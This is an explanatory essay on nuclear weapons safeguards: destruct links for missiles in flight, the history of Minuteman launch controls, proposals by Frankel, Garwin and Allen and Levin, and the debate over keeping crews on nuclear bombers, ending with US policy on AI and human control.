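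In October 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz put the softer wording to 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read both versions. The politicians thought Russia was about as likely to use nuclear weapons if Putin decided (38.5 percent) as if the computer did (39.1 percent), but they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. The difference in support was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale. The researchers suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down.

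These results give only weak support to the case for missiles that cannot be stopped after launch. The scenarios in the experiments removed human choice before launch, whereas a missile without a destruct link removes it afterwards. No respondent had to consider whether Russia could stop a weapon in flight. The politicians, whose views are closest to those of real decision-makers, showed the smallest effects. Respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, but a real enemy would struggle to confirm that a missile contained no secret receiver.

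### Control before launch

If nobody can stop a missile in flight, the safeguards on the ground have to work. In 1961 the U.S. Air Force asked a committee of scientists and officials to examine Minuteman, which was about to enter service. The resulting *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961) called the safety problem severe enough to need further action. Its main proposal was a system that would keep every missile disabled until an "enable" order arrived over a separate network. The group also wanted silo equipment to erase its codes as soon as anyone opened it, and asked for research on how launch crews react to repeated false alarms.

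Launching a Minuteman took several people. At the Delta One launch centre, now a museum, two officers had to turn their keys at the same time in switches 12 feet apart. The launch also needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an airborne command post, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*.

The coded part of the system was much weaker. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, writes that until 1977 the code that unlocked the missiles was 00000000, and that the crews knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair answers with strong evidence, citing the Air Force's own 1973 manual, which required crews to keep the switches at eight zeros, and a launch checklist with no step for changing them.

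In 1977 SAC installed new panels that needed a code from outside the launch centre, sent with the attack order. According to its official history, which Blair quotes, SAC wanted to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift, so it needed another way to prevent an unauthorized launch. For about 15 years before that, the United States had missiles that nobody could stop in flight and that two crews acting together could apparently have launched without a code from higher command.

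The early safeguards also did not rule out a launch caused by a fault. The 1962 crew manual warned that after one particular alarm, about half the conditions for launch were already in place and a single further error could start the countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair says, SAC's only plan was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid blew open. A destruct charge would have been a better last resort.

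Today's controls are stronger. The National Security Agency and US Strategic Command provide the codes that enable and launch a Minuteman III, and an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command says the system has no single point of failure. Such controls are harder to apply to submarines, which may lose contact with headquarters. Schlosser describes a safe that holds the launch keys and a second safe that holds its combination. The crew need a radio message to open the second safe, but they can use a blowtorch if Washington has been destroyed and no message comes.

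### Aiming at the ocean

Retargeting a missile on the ground was once slow. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, retargeting one early Minuteman could take 16 to 24 hours, and retargeting the whole force could take 45 days. The 1961 group considered storing two or six targets in each missile for crews to choose from. It also imagined SAC's commander sending a new latitude and longitude directly to a missile, but wasn't sure how leaders would choose sensibly among so many options.

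In the 1970s SAC introduced the Command Data Buffer, which automated much of this. Headquarters could send new coordinates to a missile base or launch crew, and a computer would calculate the trajectory and transmit it to the missile without anyone having to visit the silo.

Quick retargeting also made it practical to keep missiles pointed at the ocean in peacetime. Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in January 1994 to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by the end of May.

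This protects against a launch caused by a fault. If an American missile's peacetime settings are still in place, the warhead should fall into the sea. Russian satellites would still see the launch, and Russia might have to wait some minutes to learn where the missile was heading, but no city would be destroyed. The protection is weaker against a rogue crew, who might be able to select a wartime target before firing.

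Aiming missiles at the ocean does not prevent a strike ordered by mistake. Horowitz and colleagues cite ten seconds as the time needed to restore the wartime targets, which is too short for anyone to discover that an alarm was false. A president who believed the alarm would also want those targets restored so that the missiles would reach Russia.

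## The case for a destruct link on nuclear missiles

When a missile leaves its silo without permission, every safeguard on the ground has already failed. Without a destruct link, the government can only warn the target country and wait. A link would give it roughly another 20 minutes to stop the weapon, according to Frankel, whose 1990 proposal is probably the most detailed public one.

He was thinking mainly of unauthorized launches. He suggested that during the Cold War an unauthorized launch may have been about as likely as an authorized one. That is a guess, since nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile at an enemy, but the United States did spend almost nothing on ways to undo an unauthorized launch. Later supporters have worried more about launches that leaders order because of a false alarm.

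### Detecting the launch and deciding what to do

Frankel's system would detect the launch, inform a control centre, let someone decide whether to abort, transmit a code to the missile, destroy it and notify the target country.

A crew that fires a missile without permission won't report it, so the government needs equipment that can detect the launch without the crew's help. For land-based missiles, Frankel suggested sensors beside the silos, radar near the missile fields and the satellites that watch for the heat of rocket exhaust. American satellites could already see American launches as well as Soviet ones. News of a Soviet launch supposedly reached American command centres in less than a minute, and there is no obvious reason why news of an American launch should take longer. Satellites or shipborne radar could also detect a launch from a submarine.

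The people who can order a launch would also decide whether to abort it, since anyone else with the destruct codes could cancel the president's attack. Frankel wanted separate people to handle launching and destroying missiles at lower levels, where officers carry out launches but can't order them. A crew that fired without permission would then have no control over the destruct signal.

The drawback is that after a mistaken launch, nobody could overrule leaders who still believed the false alarm.

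### Why Frankel preferred to destroy the weapon in space

Blowing up the missile while its engines are still burning has several advantages. Test missiles already carry the equipment to do this, and a transmitter near the launch site can reach them without a satellite. The target country's radars would not detect the missile, even if its satellites had detected the exhaust.

But the engines might well stop before leaders reached a decision, so Frankel thought it unsafe to rely on this method alone.

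He preferred to destroy the weapon in mid-course, while it coasts through space. This gives leaders more time to decide and keeps the explosion far from the ground. But the target country will probably see the warhead coming, so somebody has to explain what it is and what will happen to it.

### A 12-watt signal

The control centre would send its code to a geosynchronous satellite, which stays above the same point on the equator and would relay the code to the warhead. Two or three of these satellites would cover most flight paths. Frankel calculated how powerful the satellite's transmitter would have to be.

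He assumed the satellite would send 50 different codes of 32 bits each, repeating the set so that every code was sent six times to guard against errors, which makes 50 × 32 × 6 = 9,600 bits. He allowed ten minutes of the flight for this, but the transmitter would be silent for about nine-tenths of that time, leaving 60 seconds to send the data. The satellite would therefore have to send 160 bits per second, which is very slow.

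Slow signals need only a narrow band of frequencies, so the receiver picks up little noise along with them. The noise power is

$$P_n = kT\,\Delta\nu,$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ is the noise temperature of the receiver and $\Delta\nu$ is the width of the band. With a temperature of 300 kelvin and a band of 160 hertz, the noise comes to about $6.6 \times 10^{-19}$ watts. A signal ten times as strong as the noise is usually good enough, but Frankel asked for one a hundred times as strong to cover losses.

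A dish on the satellite would concentrate the signal on the earth. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a dish 40 centimetres across covers the side of the earth facing it fairly evenly, and makes the signal $G = 158$ times as strong as it would be if it spread out in all directions. The warhead can't keep an antenna pointed at the satellite, so its antenna has to work in every direction. The price is that it catches only the power falling on a small area, $\sigma = \lambda^2/4\pi$, or about 8 square centimetres. The satellite is about $R$ = 42,000 kilometres away, so its transmitter needs a power of

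$$P_0 = \frac{100\,P_n \times 4\pi R^2}{G\,\sigma} \approx 12\ \text{watts}.$$

That is roughly the power a household LED bulb uses. The signal would reach the warhead at about half the strength of a GPS signal on the ground, and every smartphone can pick up GPS.

The result also holds under harsher assumptions. Fifty codes might be enough for a rogue launch from one missile field, but a false alarm could trigger the launch of 400 missiles. Sending 400 codes instead of 50 would take eight times the power, or 96 watts. Finishing the broadcast in one minute instead of ten would raise that tenfold, to 960 watts, which is still within the range of an ordinary communications satellite. Transmitter power is therefore not a good reason to reject a destruct link.

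But the calculation covers only the noise inside the receiver. The signal from a one-watt transmitter 1,000 kilometres from the warhead, on the right frequency, would be about as strong as the satellite's and might drown it out. The target country would have no reason to do this, but whoever had launched the missile without permission might. The warhead's speed of 7 kilometres per second could also shift the frequency by up to 70 kilohertz, hundreds of times the width of the band, so the receiver would have to search for the signal. Satellite receivers do this routinely, but this one would have to do it after years in a silo attached to a nuclear warhead.

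A strong signal also doesn't help if the decision comes too late. Suppose an ICBM flies for 30 minutes, the control centre learns of the launch after one minute, and the broadcast takes ten minutes. If the broadcast has to end just before the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, leaders have about 18 minutes to decide. If they want to destroy the warhead at the top of its arc, they have about four.

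Frankel expected most of the cost to come from the satellites and from fitting receivers into the re-entry vehicles, but he gave no price. He conceded that putting coded locks on the Navy's weapons would be much cheaper. This weakens his case for the link, since his main purpose was to stop unauthorized launches and a good lock prevents many of them. It weakens the case less for mistaken launches, because leaders who believe a false alarm will supply the code.

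### Showing the other side that the weapon is gone

The cheapest and technically simplest signal would just disarm the warhead, which would then fall to earth without a nuclear explosion, but Frankel thought this could not be the only option.

Suppose an American crew fires one missile at Russia without permission. The president has the warhead disarmed and tells Moscow. Russian radar still shows an incoming warhead, and a live one would look the same. A president who had planned a surprise attack would also have good reason to say that the missile was an accident and now harmless. The Russians would learn the truth when the warhead landed, but by then they might have fired back.

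An ordinary explosive charge could break up the re-entry vehicle in a way radar would detect. Designers could add a charge with little extra weight, or perhaps use the explosive already inside the warhead. It would have to wreck the weapon without setting off a nuclear explosion. However, the pieces would continue along nearly the same path because there is no air in space to slow them. Frankel admitted that a dishonest government might stage an explosion that left the warhead intact and on course.

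For firmer proof, he suggested setting off the warhead itself at very low power, preferably near the top of its arc. Satellites could detect the X-rays, which would be hard to fake and would be convincing evidence that the weapon no longer existed. Otherwise, this seems a poor solution. The 1963 treaty that ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere also bans nuclear explosions in space. A country already alarmed by a missile might mistake a nuclear flash overhead for the start of an attack on its satellites. Officers who dislike a radio signal that disables their weapons would probably object even more to one that detonates them.

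Whatever the method, the target country would need to know where to look. Frankel wanted the control centre to have its own hotline for immediately sending that country the missile's position, timing and path, so that it could watch the destruction on radar.

The more missiles are coming, the more proof the target country needs that they are harmless. If there is only one, a government that waits risks one terrible explosion but keeps nearly all its forces, so it can accept assurance by phone. If there are 200, waiting might leave it unable to retaliate, and a promise that all of them are harmless would be much harder to accept. A destruct link is therefore more likely to prevent a war after an unauthorized launch by one crew than after a president orders a large attack by mistake. Even in the second case, disarming the warheads would save the people at their targets.

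### Cruise missiles are easier to turn but harder to notice

A signal can redirect a cruise missile in flight because the missile has wings, a running engine and a computer that steers it all the way, whereas a warhead coasting through space has little ability to change where it lands. Frankel's missile would disarm itself, head for empty ocean and climb to a height where radar could see it more easily, and a radio beacon might announce its new course. The target country could watch the missile turn away, which would be better evidence of a cancelled attack than a disarmed ballistic warhead could give. The signal could also make the missile crash or set off an ordinary explosive.

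He expected these changes to reduce a cruise missile's range only slightly and to require far less redesign than putting receivers in re-entry vehicles. A cruise missile also takes hours to arrive, which gives leaders much longer to decide.

They have to know about the launch first, but a cruise missile doesn't produce the intense heat that lets satellites spot a rocket. Frankel proposed putting a small transmitter in the missile to report its launch through a satellite. The transmitter could delay its report to avoid revealing the position of the ship or aircraft that had fired the missile. A short delay would do little harm because the missile would still have hours of flight ahead.

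A transmitter on the missile that reports its launch is less reliable than a satellite that detects the launch directly. A crew planning to fire without permission might be able to disable the transmitter beforehand. In a real attack, any broadcast from the missile could help the enemy's air defences. The easiest weapon to divert could therefore be the one whose launch its owner learns about last.

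### The promise of 1971

Frankel argued that the United States had already promised to stop a stray weapon if it could. On 30 September 1971 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war, usually known as the Accidents Agreement. Article 2 requires each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner must make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".

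According to Frankel, many American arms-control negotiators did not remember the clause or paid it little attention. The government's arms-control agency left it out of its summary of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that the two countries signed a "common understanding" related to the agreement in 1985, but Frankel found no evidence that later talks had changed the meaning of Article 2.

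The clause is weaker support for a destruct link than it first appears. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote in 1980 that it created an obligation to make every "feasible" effort to prevent nuclear war by accident. A country can make every feasible effort with the means it has and still fail, and nothing in the article plainly requires it to build new ones. Still, it is odd for a country to promise to destroy a stray weapon and never study how.

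The treaty uses the word "incident", though Frankel quotes the duty as applying after "such an accident" and Allen and Levin repeat "accident" in their 2024 article. "Incident" clearly includes an unauthorized launch. It is more doubtful whether it includes an attack that leaders ordered because of a false alarm, since they would have meant to launch and the duty could begin only once they realized their mistake.

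### Garwin, Nunn and the RAND study

The physicist Richard Garwin had written about destroying missiles after launch a decade before Frankel. In a 1979 article in the journal *International Security*, he asked whether the United States could protect its Minuteman missiles from a Soviet strike by launching them under attack. Garwin thought that a policy of launching under attack could strengthen deterrence, according to the National Security Archive (2019), while Fred Iklé, later an official under President Reagan, condemned the idea in the Washington Post. Frankel cites Garwin's article for the point that launching early looks less reckless if the owner can still destroy the missile.

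In *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*, Garwin (1997) later suggested, as one possibility among several, a destruct system that would not need a radio link to the missile. A submarine's missile would destroy itself after launch unless the submarine had first received an authorization code, which might be valid for only a few minutes. Equipment agreed on by the United States and Russia would notify Russia whenever the Americans sent the code. Any American missile launched without this notice would destroy itself.

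This design prevents an enemy from destroying missiles in flight by sending a destruct signal, because the missiles have no receiver. But it stops only unauthorized launches. A president who believed a false alarm would send the code, and nobody could then stop the missiles. In a real war, missiles fired by a submarine that had lost contact with headquarters would destroy themselves, which would give an enemy more reason to attack the transmitters. Garwin called his paper a "first rough draft" and said such systems deserved serious study.

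He also wanted the United States to pay for destruct systems on Russian missiles while installing them on its own. This makes sense because a destruct link mostly protects the people the missile is aimed at. Americans would benefit directly from a link on Russian missiles, and from one on American missiles mainly because it might prevent Russian retaliation. Frankel had likewise proposed that the two countries share satellites, with each keeping its secret circuitry in a separate package.

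In Aviation Week's *Cheap Missile Defense*, Sam Nunn, a former senator and co-founder of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, called destruct packages on American and Russian missiles the shortest and cheapest route to missile defence. They would not stop a deliberate attack, because the attacker would not send the destruct signal. But if a missile were launched by accident, destroying it with a radio signal from its owner would be easier than hitting the warhead with an interceptor. The United States would have to persuade Russia to fit the packages, though, whereas it can buy interceptors by itself.

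Nunn's organization, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, commissioned a RAND study and released it in 2003 with a call for Presidents Bush and Putin to act (*Nunn Urges Presidents Bush and Putin to Address Nuclear Dangers*). The researchers examined ten ways to reduce the risk of accidental and unauthorized launches, including destruct devices on warheads. They proposed beginning consultations on destruct systems within a year and deploying a mid-course system in five to seven years, according to Mosher's (2004) summary for the National Academy of Sciences, *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*. They wanted the United States to act sooner on other measures, such as moving its missile submarines away from Russia.

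At a seminar reported in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), David Mosher of RAND found a different option particularly compelling. He wanted each country to put heat, noise and motion sensors around its missile silos and let the other country see the readings. At the time, Russia's satellites could see American missile fields only a quarter of the time. In a false alarm, the sensors could show Moscow that no missile had left its silo, before anyone there ordered a reply.

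For that danger, sensors look like the better investment. They are cheap, require no changes to the warheads, and have no destruct code for a spy to steal. But they can't stop a missile after launch, and silo sensors give no information about submarines. Mosher estimates that a Trident submarine close to Russia could strike within about ten minutes. Frankel's planned broadcast would take that long, so a destruct system for such a missile would need a much faster signal, and leaders would have to decide almost at once.

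### Allen and Levin's proposal for Sentinel

In September 2024 John Allen and Peter Levin revived the idea in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. In the article, which Levin's company Amida republished, they ask the Pentagon to equip Sentinel, the missile due to replace Minuteman III, with a way to disarm its warheads after launch.

They propose a one-way link that would let the president abort an attack "in case of accident or reconciliation". Including reconciliation makes their proposal broader than Frankel's, because the president could also abort an attack if the two governments made peace while the missiles were in the air. Opponents have most reason to fear this use, since an enemy might force such a deal with threats.

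Their main example is Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983. If he had followed his training and the Soviet Union had retaliated, they write, his superiors would have realized within minutes that they had made a horrific mistake. That may be too confident, because leaders who have just fired on a warning might need more than a few minutes without any sign of attack to stop believing it. But without a destruct link, the Soviet leaders could not have stopped the missiles even if they had discovered the mistake quickly.

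The article describes when a signal could get through. Ground stations, ships or satellites could reach the missile during the five minutes or so when its engines are burning. Radio would also work for the next 20 to 25 minutes, while the missile coasts. When the warhead enters the atmosphere, it heats the air around it into a plasma that blocks radio waves. The plasma clears only a few seconds before detonation, and probably only a transmitter in space could reach the warhead then.

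Allen and Levin say that current technology could deliver an abort command even then. Their comparison with GPS, which sends about 50 bits per second, suggests that transmission would be fast enough. At that rate, one of Frankel's 32-bit codes would take about two-thirds of a second, and a more modern 128-bit code about two and a half seconds. Relying on those seconds would be rash, since the receiver would first have to find the signal again after the plasma cleared, but they could be a last resort.

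The paper is less convincing on what should happen when the signal arrives. It says the signal could destroy the rocket on the way up, redirect it into outer space, or disarm the warhead before or during its descent. An ICBM doesn't reach the speed needed to leave the earth, so a redirected one would still come down somewhere. Disarming is more practical, but the paper doesn't explain how the target country would know it had worked, a problem Frankel had treated as central 34 years earlier.

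A link on Sentinel would also cover only part of the arsenal. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads, by the article's count, and around 400 land-based missiles, which currently carry one warhead each. About half the active arsenal is on submarines. Starting with the land-based missiles is reasonable, because leaders might feel they had to launch them before an attack destroyed them. But a link on Sentinel would not stop a missile fired from a submarine without permission.

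Sentinel's troubles could help or hurt the proposal. The programme ran so far over budget and schedule that the Pentagon had to certify that it should continue. *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* (Korda and Knight-Boyle, 2025) reported that the Air Force would also have to dig new silos because it could not reuse most of the old ones as planned. The delay leaves more time to add a receiver to the design. But officials trying to rescue a late and expensive missile are unlikely to welcome a new device in every re-entry vehicle, especially one the Air Force has never wanted.

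Neither the Air Force nor the Pentagon appears to have answered Allen and Levin in public. Official work on related questions has concentrated on the time before a launch. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of ways to give the president longer to decide on using nuclear weapons. The resulting report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), recommended better warning, better-prepared advisers, and forces and communications more likely to survive an attack. The options listed in its executive summary, about a dozen, do not include stopping a missile after launch. The report also advised against giving up the ability to launch quickly.

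Congress later required an independent "fail-safe" review of American nuclear systems, and President Biden ordered it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says the review is meant to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. A destruct link would fit that purpose well, but whether the reviewers considered one is not publicly known. Nunn has urged other nuclear states to conduct their own reviews.

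## The case for keeping a crew aboard nuclear aircraft

Unlike a ballistic missile, a bomber can carry a nuclear weapon for hours before anyone has decided to use it. People who want nuclear aircraft to keep their crews are mostly worried about those hours.

Alexander Velez-Green, a defence analyst in Washington, argued in The Bulletin's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016) that armed forces should automate many things, but not nuclear bombers. Russian media had just reported that a planned hypersonic bomber would have an uncrewed version. Nobody had confirmed this, but in 2012 the commander of Russia's long-range aviation had said that Russia was considering a pilotless nuclear bomber.

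He set out the reasons more fully in 2019 with Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. On an uncrewed patrol, only a radio link and the onboard software control the weapon. Encryption can protect the link, and the software can fly the aircraft home if the link fails, but Horowitz and colleagues point out that these measures don't always work. If the software goes wrong while the link is down, nobody can intervene. On a crewed bomber, the crew could switch off the faulty computer or use a hardware cut-out, which physically disconnects a system whatever its software is doing.

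The same switch would help against hackers. They might break in through the radio, or infect the software that mechanics load before take-off. In the worst case, a third party would take over one country's bomber and use it to attack another, and the two countries would go to war. Horowitz and colleagues consider this unlikely. A state could more easily lose an aircraft with a nuclear weapon aboard, much as the United States lost a stealth drone over Iran in 2011.

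One objection to keeping a crew aboard is that missiles have none. General James Cartwright made this point when he was vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and he saw nothing that required a person in the bomber, according to the Atlantic Council's *Does the Long-Range Strike Bomber need nuclear capability*. Horowitz and colleagues reply that nobody sends a missile on patrol, so a fault in flight may send it to the wrong place but can't turn a patrol into a nuclear strike.

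That is a good reply for patrols. It is much weaker for an uncrewed bomber that stays on the ground until leaders order an attack, because such an aircraft is in effect a slow missile that might still be recallable. Scharre himself objects only to uncrewed flights with nuclear weapons. In Defense One's *The B-21 Bomber Should Be Unmanned on Day 1* (2016), he and Kelley Sayler urged the US Air Force to give its new bomber an uncrewed option from the start, because it could then stay in the air for longer.

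### What the US Air Force has said

Air Force generals have mostly agreed with him about the nuclear mission. When Lieutenant General James Kowalski ran Air Force Global Strike Command in the early 2010s, he told reporters that he was "not particularly vested either way" but hadn't heard a good argument for an uncrewed bomber. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he mainly doubted whether software could reliably bring a half-billion-dollar aircraft back to an American base from the chaos of a nuclear war.

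In its 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, the Air Force addressed the question only briefly, writing that nuclear strike might not be technically feasible without new safeguards and that the service might not consider it even with them. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Global Strike Command, said he expected the B-21 to have a crew. "I like the man in the loop", he added, particularly for an aircraft that also carries nuclear weapons.

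In Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*, an unnamed senior defence official gave perhaps the plainest reason for keeping a crew, saying that aircraft with pilots on board land where the pilots want them to.

None of this amounts to a ban, since the plan left the possibility open and the generals were giving their opinions. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *B-21 Raider* describes the aircraft as nuclear-capable and "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations", and it doesn't rule out flying nuclear missions without a crew. But in 2017 Scharre said that nobody in the American defence community seemed to be promoting nuclear drones, which people there considered a crazy idea, according to Discover's *Report Tells Pentagon to Beware Nuclear Drone Bombers*.

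Under current plans, the B-21 will start with a crew and may later fly without one. General Stephen Davis, the head of Global Strike Command, called optional crewing "a future capability" in a January 2026 interview with The War Zone (*B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command's Top General*). He was preparing crews for the first aircraft, which should reach Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027. The bomber is still in testing. *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* (Cook, 2026) reports that a B-21 released a conventional weapon in early November 2026.

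In July 2026 the Air Force decided that two pilots would fly each B-21. Davis's predecessor had recommended one pilot and a weapon systems officer, according to *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026). Trevithick also sees strong signs that the design already includes a lot of automation, which might one day make uncrewed flight possible.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* says that two pilots best suit the bomber's missions and that the service wants to keep the combat experience of its weapon systems officers, some of whom will retrain as pilots. It doesn't cite human control of nuclear weapons as a reason for the decision. The reasons it gives might no longer apply if automation improves enough, but the worry about a nuclear weapon on an aircraft with nobody aboard would remain.

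### What a crew can do

A crew can check an attack order, notice that something is wrong, isolate a faulty system, and refuse to attack.

Checking the order is probably the least valuable of the crew's functions, because computers are good at comparing codes. When Strategic Air Command tested its go codes in the winter of 1957–58, poorly briefed crews were one of the main reasons missions failed. A person might find it odd that a valid attack order had arrived on a calm day with no alert, but that is part of noticing that something is wrong, which is a separate function.

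Horowitz and colleagues argue that people can draw on context that no programmer would think to write into a rule, while rule-based software often performs badly in situations its designers didn't foresee. The usual example is Stanislav Petrov's false alarm of 1983, when Soviet computers displayed "launch" and then "missile strike", although the satellites had measured only a flash.

But Petrov was in a command post on the ground, where he could see the warning data and telephone his superiors. A bomber crew over the Arctic, with only a radio and their instruments, would struggle to find out whether a satellite warning was false. Removing the crew from an aircraft would also still leave people like Petrov in the warning system.

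Crews are better placed to notice trouble with their own aircraft, but even then they miss things. On 23 August 1962, a nuclear-armed B-52 on airborne alert was supposed to fly from the far north of Canada to Alaska. The crew made a navigation error, flew about 20 degrees off course, and came within 300 miles of Soviet airspace near Wrangel Island. American planners believed Soviet fighters based there could reach that far. The evidence for the incident is good, since the political scientist Scott Sagan describes it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of nuclear accidents and near misses that draws on declassified military records.

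SAC decided to move the route further from the Soviet Union. The change had not taken effect when the Cuban missile crisis began two months later, and bombers flew the old route throughout the crisis.

An uncrewed aircraft with modern navigation would be less likely to make that mistake. It could make others, and it would have no navigator to realize that the sun was in the wrong place. The 1962 case is a reason not to assume that several trained people in an aircraft will always know where it is, but it doesn't show that software is safer.

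In August 2007, ground staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, and the crew flew them to Louisiana without knowing they were nuclear. The crew were the last people who could have caught the mistake before take-off, but the officer who inspected the missiles looked only under one wing, where the missiles had dummy warheads. The Air Force took about 36 hours to realize that the nuclear warheads were missing. Official investigations made this one of the best-documented failures of a nuclear bomber crew.

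### Faults in the air

The argument for crews is stronger when a machine fails in flight and there is time to deal with it. In October 2008 a faulty unit on a Qantas airliner sent false readings to its flight computers, which twice pushed the nose down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than a hundred people. The pilots regained control, stopped trusting the automation and landed at a remote airfield in Western Australia. No one flying the aircraft by radio could have judged its behaviour as quickly, particularly over a poor link.

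A B-2 bomber had suffered a similar failure that February while taking off from Guam. Moisture had got into its air sensors, so its computers miscalculated the airspeed and raised the nose far too steeply. The aircraft stalled, and the pilots had no height or time to isolate the fault. Both ejected, and the bomber, which was carrying no weapons, crashed beside the runway.

Official investigators examined both accidents, so the facts are well established, but neither accident involved a nuclear weapon. The accidents suggest that a crew helps most with faults that develop slowly at high altitude. This favours keeping a crew on long nuclear patrols, which take place mostly at high altitude.

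Crews can also cause accidents. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 caught fire because a crew member had put foam cushions over a heating vent under a seat. The cushions ignited when another crew member used hot air from the engines to warm the cold cabin. An uncrewed bomber would not have carried cushions or needed cabin heating.

Horowitz and colleagues are arguing about control of the weapon rather than about crashes, but a crash can also cause a loss of control. A crew can guard the weapons only while they can stay in the aircraft. The crew at Thule lost control of four hydrogen bombs when they had to bail out.

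### Arkhipov and the torpedo

The best-known story of a person aboard a weapon platform preventing nuclear war comes from a submarine. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it had a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was stiflingly hot, its batteries were running down, and its crew had been out of touch with Moscow.

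Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, thought war might have started and ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, was also aboard B-59. In Orlov's account, Savitsky talked to Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and surfaced the submarine.

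American naval records confirm the chase, the explosive charges and the surfacing. The evidence that anyone nearly fired the torpedo is much weaker, because it depends on what a few people remembered long afterwards, and they disagreed. Arkhipov placed the most dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead with searchlights and gunfire, and Savitsky thought he was under attack. Other submariners from the same voyage doubted Orlov's version. The popular story that three officers voted and only Arkhipov voted no goes beyond what Orlov described.

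Even if Orlov was right, the story is awkward for supporters of crews. Moscow hadn't ordered an attack, and the danger Arkhipov averted came from a tired and frightened captain who had lost his temper. An uncrewed vehicle that needed a go order would not have posed that danger.

Still, no designer can be sure that software would do nothing in a situation as strange as the one aboard B-59. The officers there could talk to each other, and one was senior enough to make the captain listen. This supports having several people control a weapon, including someone who can disagree, but it's less clear that they all have to be on board.

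### Why crews would probably obey a mistaken order

The armed forces train crews to check that an order is valid and then carry it out, and do not want them to decide whether an attack is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. A bomber crew would have the same difficulty in judging an order.

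In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held a hearing on this authority, the first by either house's foreign affairs committee since 1976. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the country's nuclear forces, testified that officers must refuse an illegal order. When senators asked what would happen after a refusal, he said he didn't know exactly.

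The duty to refuse unlawful orders gives little protection against a mistaken launch. If a president believes a false warning and orders retaliation, the codes will be valid and the order will probably look lawful. The crew won't have seen the evidence. A crew member who refused would be guessing that the president was wrong, and would be abandoning the mission if the attack were real.

One crew's refusal would not stop a mistaken attack by several bombers. Suppose ten bombers receive a valid go order after a false alarm, and each crew decides separately whether to obey. If each crew has an even chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refuse is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. If each has a 90 percent chance of refusing, at least one bomber attacks about 65 percent of the time, since $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. A bomber force whose crews refused nine valid orders in ten would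 also be useless as a deterrent.

A crew has a better chance of preventing unauthorized use, at least when the attempt begins on a single aircraft. If one officer tries to use a weapon without permission, the others can stop him, and their refusal prevents the attack because no other bomber is taking part. If somebody forges an attack order to a single aircraft, one suspicious crew is enough to stop it. This safeguard fails if the whole crew conspires, a risk that an uncrewed bomber would at least remove from the aircraft.

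A crew's independent judgment helps much more with a faulty aircraft or a forged order than with a false alarm in the warning system. In a false alarm, a crew's main advantage is that they will reliably obey a recall order.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Almost all of these promises concern the decision to attack, and none of the main American or US-Chinese ones requires a person in the aircraft.

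The closest American law comes to requiring a crew aboard is U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act passed in December 2024. It says the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. The safeguards also cover how weapons work and how forces check that a message comes from the leadership, which both matter for an uncrewed bomber because it would have to authenticate its orders by itself. But the section states a policy without detailed rules, and an operator pressing a button at a desk would also count as taking a positive human action.

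President Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. On a natural reading, recalling bombers on their way to attack is terminating nuclear use, so the promise still applies after take-off. It requires a person to take part in a recall, but it doesn't require that a recall be possible. The United States made the promise while it had hundreds of missiles that nobody could stop once launched.

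The Biden administration repeated the idea in October 2024, in the rules that accompanied NSM-25, a national security memorandum on artificial intelligence. President Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum on 5 June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new one, NSPM-11, as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

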